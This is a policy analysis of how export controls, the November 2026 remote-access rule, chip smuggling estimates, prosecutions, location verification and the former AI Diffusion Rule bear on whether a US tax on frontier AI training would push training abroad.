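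Chinese companies hurried to reserve more overseas capacity in the weeks before the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says three unnamed people told Reuters that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity abroad and that smaller developers were considering it. At about the same time, Nvidia was imposing its own limit, a 51% non-Chinese quota for its cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If that quota applies to capacity, a partner with 100,000 chips could have rented up to 49,000 to Chinese customers, far more than the government now allows without a licence.

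Chinese developers could depend heavily on foreign chips even if they rented only a small share of them. The 7,700 H100s needed for Kimi K3's main training run equal 0.1% of the computing capacity outside the United States and China. If that run was a fifth of the computing used to develop the model, doing all of the work in three months would have taken about 0.5% of that capacity.

### What losing access would cost them

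Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, The Business Times reports. If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean Moonshot gets half its computing abroad. The real share could be lower, since rented Nvidia chips are probably better for training than whatever it would use instead.

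Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. This suggests Z.ai still needs foreign chips, even though it has a large new data centre of Chinese chips.

The rule is only partly to blame for these delays. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers, a technique called distillation, and this had held up GLM-5.5 before the rule took effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of the combined effect of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Developers can also adapt. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says a new design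 lets it match models three or four times its size.

### Objections to the rule

Morrison Foerster call several of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s statements about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". Landlords with Chinese tenants could point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, which said that they weren't exporting anything, and to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, which stated that it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips. But the same guidance requires a licence for chips that are "for" Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, so officials could argue that a landlord who bought chips to fill one Chinese customer's order was buying them for that customer.

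BIS has a stronger case for regulating future shipments, because it has long attached conditions to the chips it allows abroad. Tang and Tran's working group thought that limiting who could use chips in overseas data centres was "quite doable". The 90-day deadline is easier to challenge, because it can apply to a data centre that has received no new chips and has not changed its business. However, BIS threatens to restrict future exports as a penalty, so an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips may choose to comply rather than contest the deadline.

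BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who have to enforce the rule may therefore have had less say in whether it was workable, although its unusual origin isn't in itself a legal defect.

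Enforcement will be difficult. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary that hides its identity, as Tang and Tran say some have done. The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to enforce, because the same chips can recommend videos or train a language model. A cloud provider would have to monitor its customers' work to tell the difference, and Tang and Tran warn that this would also expose the data of ordinary users, including university researchers. They expect well-chosen thresholds to exclude most of those users from monitoring, since typical research needs far less computing than frontier training.

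Host countries bear some of the cost. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk.

The rule covers overseas data centres, so a Chinese developer could still try to rent chips inside the United States, and it is unsettled whether BIS has the authority to prevent that. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing, but it isn't law. Lawmakers are also trying to add export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Renting chips in the United States wouldn't cause leakage from a US tax, because a Chinese company training there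 would owe the tax like anyone else.

### What the rule changes for a tax

Before November, Chinese developers could have responded to a US tax by renting more chips in Malaysia or Europe and winning customers from taxed American rivals. Suppose they had rented an extra 5% (an invented figure) of the capacity outside the United States and China, or about 375,000 H100-equivalents. With the roughly 400,000 they might have found at home, they could have offset 87% of a 10% fall in American frontier training. The chips at home would have offset only 45%.

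If BIS refuses most licences, the rule could therefore cut this kind of leakage by nearly half. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers had trouble outbidding other customers for the chips, as they might in a shortage.

The rule doesn't reduce leakage from American and European developers that move their own training, because they can still rent existing chips abroad. Tang and Tran describe the Remote Access Security Act as covering remote access by foreign persons, so it probably wouldn't change this for American companies.

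The rule may even encourage American companies to rent abroad. Asian data centres that expect to lose Chinese customers are looking for American ones, and the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, says they are "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Liquid Compute's hourly price for a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. A developer that rented 100,000 B300s for three months would save about $116 million at the lower price, slightly more than the $100 million tax in the earlier example. If US prices fell by as much, though, the developer would save the same amount without renting abroad.

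Few of the chips that Chinese tenants give up will suit frontier training, because even the largest known foreign site is far smaller than Colossus 2. Small sites with empty racks could still take over inference from a larger foreign site, freeing capacity there for training.

The extra capacity will also become outdated, by about 2029 if B300s, which came out in 2025, stay useful for frontier training as long as earlier chips did. After that, an American developer in Malaysia would need to rent from a local company with a licence for new chips, or from an American cloud company that was exempt.

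## Does smuggling open up other destinations?

Smuggling gives Chinese developers chips that US law denies them, but it is a poor way for a Western developer to avoid a tax. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 H100 chips. That was roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. An American developer has little reason to buy smuggled chips, because it can lawfully send its own to most allied countries. Smuggling could still add to leakage by helping untaxed Chinese rivals grow.

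### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It counted chips leaving the lawful supply chain (diversion) and, separately, chips on sale in China (resale). A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Epoch compiled 12 cases of chip diversion using indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for 89% of that computing power. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

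Epoch then adjusted the total in three ways. It allowed for the chance that some of the chips never reached China, counting the Megaspeed case as anything from zero to 50,000 chips. It took off about 20% for inaccurate reports. Finally, it divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks becomes public, about 25%. With midpoints for the two big cases, the public total falls to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and the calculation is:

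191,000 × 80% ÷ 25% ≈ 610,000

Epoch drew random values for each uncertain number instead of using midpoints, and got a median of 530,000.

For resale, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the trade and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method gave a median estimate of 700,000.

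The combined estimate of 660,000 gives more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing.

### Why the range is so wide

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If only 10% of smuggling becomes public, the calculation above gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and if 80% does, it gives about 190,000. Those two figures are almost the same as Epoch's full range for diversion, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million. (Epoch gives the upper limit of the detection rate as 80% in its main text but 60% in a note. At 60%, the low figure would be about 255,000.)

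There is no good way to measure this rate. Epoch based its 25% partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that detection should be easier for chips than for some other illegal goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but investigators take years to build cases, so some of the smuggling from 2025 may not be public yet.

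Epoch considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the public cases alone don't establish this. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips and only half of the Supermicro chips went to China, the public cases would come to about 100,000. The total would then exceed 300,000 only if at least two-thirds of smuggling had gone unnoticed.

Epoch averaged the two estimates, so the combined range is narrower than either original range. Averaging cancels out errors only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both methods rely on a handful of newspapers, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the combined range.

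### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, made the best-known earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their median was about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch's comparison gives these medians:

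| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and ChinaTalk, chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch, chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch, H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians of uncertain quantities don't add up exactly.)

The gap is wider in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch thinks smugglers moved more powerful chips. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300.

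The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale method on CNAS's. Grunewald and Fist made a more independent check. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024 and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call this data patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can claim to have any number of chips.

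### Later evidence

Trade records offer another check, and they don't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade for 2024 and 2025. Epoch's case data imply prices of $31,000 to $42,000 per chip. At those prices, the gap equals 76,000 to 103,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of Epoch's total for the two years.

Smuggling would explain why the chips appear in only one country's records. Selling them is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them from customs. But part of the gap could also come from differences in classification, so the gap doesn't prove that any particular shipment was illegal.

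C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller quantities in public documents. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, also reported purchases by universities. C4ADS separately traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025.

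Those 50 shipments are worth less than half a per cent of the trade gap. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings are better evidence of who buys the chips and which countries they pass through than of the size of the trade.

### What is proved and what is alleged

The Supermicro case is the largest prosecution so far. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They haven't given an exact figure for the rest.

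One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court will sentence him in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty. The third defendant, a former sales manager in Taiwan, hasn't appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme (Supermicro, 2026).

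Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy to break export controls, but not that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China or that Liaw is guilty.

The Megaspeed case is less certain, though it accounts for nearly 40% of the computing power on Epoch's list. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had found about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 or so could have been in China or in unchecked warehouses. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it found.

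In November 2026 the US government confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Commerce Department had begun looking into the company in 2024. Its agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company that month.

Bloomberg has since found evidence that complicates Nvidia's account. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is 44,000 H100-equivalents. The figures Nvidia gave US officials for sales to Megaspeed through hardware partners were also 50,000 chips too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no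 Megaspeed hardware.

None of this shows that the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules and says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has said investigators "debunked" the claims in 2025. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traces Megaspeed's corporate links to past Chinese state investment, but the company may still have kept its chips in Malaysia.

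| Case | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant yet to appear |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips missing in 2025 | Criminal investigation; company denies wrongdoing |
| Servers sent by a California man | $300 million | Charged in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China |
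| Front company in Florida | 400 A100s | Prosecutors' account in court |

The proved quantities are therefore only a small part of the 660,000. Evidence from sellers, trade records and one guilty plea makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but the total depends on an assumption about how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

### The black-market premium

Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, but individual deals vary more. In one case, dealers received $103 million for about 2,000 chips that had cost $50 million, or 2.1 times the original price. In another, the price of 4,800 chips rose from $180 million to $230 million, or 1.3 times the original.

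Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips didn't cost substantially more than chips bought lawfully in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. Smuggled chips may still have sold for more than the manufacturer's price, since an ordinary American buyer may also pay a distributor more than that. Smugglers must earn some margin in any case. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's yearly budget for enforcing export controls.

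Prices seem to have risen since then. In October 2026, a mainland seller quoted three times the previous year's price for an H200 server, which suggests that restricted chips have become harder to get. But a worldwide shortage raises lawful prices too, so the quote doesn't show that the premium has tripled.

### Would a taxed developer buy smuggled chips?

Smuggled chips would save a taxed developer money only if:

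tax saved > black-market premium + expected penalties + cost of running chips without support

The Carnegie Endowment's data-centre model gives a rough idea of the first cost. A 100-megawatt site needs very roughly $6 billion of capital spending, about $4.5 billion of it for computing equipment. Paying 1.5 times the normal price for that equipment would add $2.25 billion, and paying double would add $4.5 billion. Each 1% of revenue is worth about $170 million to the owner, so the tax would have to reach:

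$2.25 billion ÷ $170 million per 1% ≈ 13% of revenue

$4.5 billion ÷ $170 million per 1% ≈ 26% of revenue

A lawful move that delays a site by a year costs only as much as a 3.2% levy.

Penalties raise the cost further. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export. If a developer had a 25% chance of paying the full fine, the expected cost would be half the value of the chips, or another 13% of revenue. Epoch's 25% is the share of smuggling that becomes public, not the chance of a fine, and few smugglers have paid that much. But a large American company is much easier to punish than a small trading firm in Asia, and has far more to lose. Its managers could also go to prison, for up to 20 years on the most serious charge in the Supermicro indictment.

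Even if the CNAS finding is right and the premium is close to zero, the legal risk alone makes smuggling a much worse option than moving to Canada or Norway. If the premium is larger, smuggling compares even less well as sites get bigger. The premium for a 1-gigawatt site would be $22 billion to $45 billion, which is more than a developer would pay in 20 years of a $1 billion tax on one frontier run a year.

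Companies have a good reason to buy smuggled chips only if they can't get enough legal ones, and most known buyers are Chinese. A US tax doesn't apply to their training in China, so it wouldn't directly push them to smuggle. It could do so indirectly if they won customers from American developers and needed more chips to serve them.

One episode suggests that smuggling increases when China loses a lawful source of chips. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between then and July, when the government lifted the restriction. The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad could also increase smuggling, because they close off another lawful source.

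To see how much this could matter, imagine that a US tax raised smuggling by a quarter from its 2025 level of 480,000 H100-equivalents, and that a third of the extra chips went to frontier training:

480,000 × 25% × 1/3 = 40,000 H100-equivalents

If the tax prevented 10% of American frontier training in 2027, or about 890,000 H100-equivalents, this would add 4.5 percentage points to the leakage rate. Doubling the amount of smuggling would add 18 points. By comparison, releasing the H200s held in Hong Kong and switching some Chinese chips from inference to training could together add 45 points.

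### From scattered servers to a frontier cluster

Even if one developer gathered all the smuggled chips in Epoch's central estimate at a single site, the chips would have only 45% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and they are spread among many buyers. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The largest seller in the Financial Times investigation handled about $400 million of chips, which is perhaps 10,000 chips.

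The chips also come from several generations. A developer can use H100s and B200s for separate jobs, but in a single run the faster chips often have to wait for the slower ones unless engineers divide the work carefully.

Nvidia says it gives no service or support to diverted systems. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson calling diversion "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. Nvidia has an interest in convincing lawmakers that smuggling is already unattractive, but the point is plausible for frontier training. Parts fail often in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, and the owner of a smuggled cluster would have to find replacements on the black market.

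These problems matter less for smaller runs. Moonshot would need about 7,700 H100s to repeat Kimi K3's main training run in three months. If the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment were typical of the whole scheme, they would contain roughly 16,000 chips, with the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. If one buyer had received all of them, it would have had nearly four times the computing power needed for such a run.

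### Demand outside China

Russia is the only other destination with clear evidence of demand. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russian customers from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets its chips from Malaysia. These are offers rather than confirmed deliveries. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

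Even if all of those 9,000 chips were H100s, they would have only 0.6% of Colossus 2's computing power. Western developers also have legal and political reasons unrelated to chips to avoid Russia, so it isn't a realistic destination for taxed training.

Malaysia, Singapore, India and Vietnam appear in smuggling cases as places that chips pass through, but there is little sign that local developers buy smuggled chips to train frontier models. These developers can rent computing power from an American cloud company, and until November 2026 most developers in Malaysia and Singapore could import Nvidia's chips without a licence. Now that they need one, demand for smuggled chips could appear, but investigators might miss it because they have mostly looked for chips going to China.

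### Inspections and licences

Inspections have a mixed record. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Supermicro case tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors. Megaspeed and Nvidia cite the 2025 inspections as evidence that nothing was missing, but the Justice Department is still investigating.

Sellers' own checks have sometimes worked better. Gerut describes a case in which three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, most of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance checks stopped that purchase and an attempt to buy another 500 servers.

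BIS has had few people for this work. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the number of staff working on export controls, according to Gerut. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million of penalties and forfeitures for illegal sales of chip technology to China, but at least $347 million of that came from two cases about chipmaking equipment and design software, not AI chips.

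The November rule on licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries should make large diversion schemes harder. A company like Megaspeed would now need permission for each new purchase, which gives officials a chance to ask where its existing chips are. But officials would still have to check the answers. Smugglers could also switch to countries where imports of the chips need no licence, such as India, which C4ADS has already found on smuggling routes.

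Host countries have also begun to act against smuggling. Malaysia has required permits for shipping US-origin AI chips since 2025. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 server units worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). In October they stopped another $12.2 million of servers (Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). If smuggling explained the whole trade gap between Malaysia and China, the October seizure would equal less than three days of smuggling.

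Stricter enforcement also affects lawful data centres. Bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. That could leave American developers with fewer lawful sites to move to.

### Chip location checks

Location checks would let officials find out whether a chip is where its owner says it is, without sending an inspector. In the main version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds:

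300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres at most

A chip in mainland China would be too far away to reply that quickly to a server in Singapore. Checks like this can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply or no reply doesn't show where it is, because the chip may just have a poor connection or be switched off. Officials would have to follow up, but they could concentrate on the suspicious cases instead of inspecting data centres at random.

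The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking where chips are, and its supporters disagree with the chip industry over whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could check its chips' location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account.

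The bill may require less than a location signal from every chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections, and gives it a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman objects that inspections on a regular schedule give owners time to prepare, and says they should be random or at very short notice. The Supermicro allegations support that objection.

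### The defence bill

Congress is considering these measures as part of the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

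Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a US defense bill would require businesses to track their chips, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who estimated Huawei's output, told them the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The House could vote within days, but the bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

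If the final law keeps the one-year deadline and takes effect around the new year, chip tracking may not begin until about the start of 2028. A tax that began in 2027 would then operate without tracking for most of its first year. The requirement in the March version applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad after it begins, so it wouldn't cover chips already in China. But those chips are ageing, and if the H100 stays in frontier use for about as long as earlier chips did, developers will have largely stopped using it for frontier work by 2027. Smugglers will then need to bring in newer chips to replace it.

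## Could export licences be used to stop tax-driven moves?

The US government could use export licences to stop American developers from sending chips abroad to avoid a tax, but it would have to reverse part of its current policy. Shipments to most allies need no licence, and the November 2026 rule exempts American companies in the five countries it added. Licences also do little to stop developers from renting chips that are already abroad. Congress could stop more of these moves by taxing American companies' training wherever it happens. Most other governments that might tax training, such as the European Union or California, have little or no control over where new chips go.

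### A limit on computing abroad

The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country. But it exempted most shipments to companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom, as long as the chips stayed within that group.

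A company from one of these countries that wanted to build elsewhere could apply to become a "universal validated end user". Approval let it build data centres almost anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to limit where it put its AI computing power:

- An American company could have no more than 50% outside the United States.
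- Any approved company could have no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could have no more than 7% in any one country outside that group, such as India or the UAE.

The limits covered all the AI chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, shows how much room they left:

| Limit | Most that Google could have placed there | Compared with Colossus 2 |
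|---|---|---|
| 50% outside the United States | 2.5 million | 1.7 times as much |
| 25% outside the United States and 18 allies | 1.25 million | 85% |
| 7% in any one other country | 350,000 | 24% |

Google could therefore have moved a frontier run to Finland without breaking the rule, but the 7% limit would have made a run of that size impossible in the UAE.

The 50% limit would have done little to stop a fast move either. If a company has all its chips in the United States today and new deliveries make up 60% of its computing power a year from now, it could send five-sixths of the new chips abroad before reaching 50%. It could also use its whole foreign allowance for training and keep its inference at home, since the rule didn't distinguish between the two.

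The limits would have missed some companies. They applied to owners, so a developer that rented from a foreign company had no allowance to use up. An American company that built only in the 18 allied countries seems not to have needed the approved status, and the 50% limit applied only to companies that had it.

Companies from other countries faced fixed ceilings. A company approved to build in a single country could install chips there with a combined TPP of 4.27 billion by the end of 2026, or about 270,000 H100s. BIS chose these ceilings to stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. But the world's largest site passed 270,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2025, so the ceiling for late 2026 would have been about 18 months behind. The ceilings would have limited the growth of untaxed rivals in Brazil or the Gulf, but not in France or Japan.

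To protect a tax, a government would need different limits. It could cap the computing used for frontier training instead of computing in general, and count rented chips as well as owned ones. The old rule required approved companies to tell BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data centre. That requirement would still be useful, because tax officials would learn of a move that far in advance.

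### Why the rule failed

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) analysed the rule for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* and called it unprecedented in scope and scale. They argued that it favoured Microsoft, Google and Amazon over smaller or foreign cloud companies. The three could easily get approval, while a Malaysian landlord with a half-built data centre could lose its customers. They also objected that cloud companies would have to monitor what customers did on large clusters, which would reduce confidentiality.

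Patel and colleagues expected all of the biggest American companies to keep well over half of their computing in the United States for several years, and more than three-quarters in the United States and the allied countries combined. These shares were within the rule's limits, so the rule could limit these companies without changing their plans. Limits tight enough to stop a tax-driven move would cost the companies money, and the companies would probably fight them.

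Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. That rule also ended export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

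### The draft of March 2026

The administration considered a replacement in March 2026 that would have put conditions on large orders, even from allies. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*, the conditions depended on the number of Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent:

| Size of order | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Simplified process |
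| 1,000 to 200,000 | Approval in advance and a licence |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, with possible inspections and security guarantees |

A GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 200,000 of them have a third of the computing power of Colossus 2. A new foreign site as large as today's biggest American ones would have been well above the threshold, unless the owner could split its order.

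The investment condition was based on a deal in which the UAE agreed to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. The investor gets a valuable asset in return, so Tom's Hardware overstates the cost when it writes that the deal effectively doubled the price of the hardware. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a 100-megawatt American site is worth about $10 billion to its owner after costs, so an investor required to build one could even profit.

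For the same reason, the draft would have done little to stop companies moving training abroad to avoid a tax. Amazon or Microsoft could have pointed to American data centres they were already building. A developer could have trained in Canada and met the condition by building a data centre in Ohio for inference, which the tax wouldn't cover.

The draft doesn't appear to have become a rule. BIS's November changes include no tier for orders above 200,000 chips and no requirement to invest in the United States.

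### A threat to tax data centres abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said at the White House, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then said they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take the data centres, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He didn't say how the tax would work, which companies would owe it or when it would start, and he said he hadn't yet told his own officials.

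His one example was a project in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment across four sites in September (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). Trump had already objected to it on September 14, according to Kaleva's *Trump* (2026). The Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the next day that he was "not very worried" and didn't expect Google to withdraw (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*).

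Finland's own regulator has been a more immediate obstacle. In October it told Google to stop work on its data centers there because the company had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was complete (Hong 2026, *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*).

Stan found that a White House summary repeated Trump's remarks but that none of that day's releases set out a policy. No bill or regulation seems to have followed by early December. A president can't create a tax alone, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. They might support a tax on technology companies, but many of their voters don't want more data centres at home. *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, calls opposition to data centres a potent issue in the midterm elections.

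A tax like this, combined with a tax on training at home, could prevent a lot of leakage. If an American company owed 3% of revenue on its site in Texas and 3% on its site in Finland, it would have no tax reason to prefer Finland. A higher rate abroad would encourage companies to bring work back. But if the tax covered only companies that build data centres, OpenAI could still rent from G42 in Abu Dhabi without paying it. The law would have to tax the developer that uses the chips as well as the company that owns the building.

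Even a vague threat makes moving less attractive. In the Carnegie model, a levy of 3.2% of revenue at home costs as much as a year's delay in building abroad. Suppose a company sees a one in three chance that Congress will later impose the same levy on its foreign site. On average it would then save only two-thirds of the tax by moving, so the home levy would have to reach:

3.2% ÷ 2/3 = 4.8% of revenue

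### What the statute allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could quickly bring back a worldwide licence requirement. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) summarises the agency's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and issue new rules without first asking for public comment. The act also exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of agency decisions, though a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

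Those powers are for national security and foreign policy. The act directs BIS to restrict exports that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of other countries in ways that harm American security, and to protect American leadership in technology. The act's stated purposes do not include protecting a tax.

Officials could still make a security argument. The Diffusion Rule held that moving advanced models abroad, or the means to make them, increases the risk of theft, even when the destination is an ally with strong controls. An AI-risk tax is also based on the idea that frontier training endangers other people, and a disaster caused by a model trained in Norway could reach the United States.

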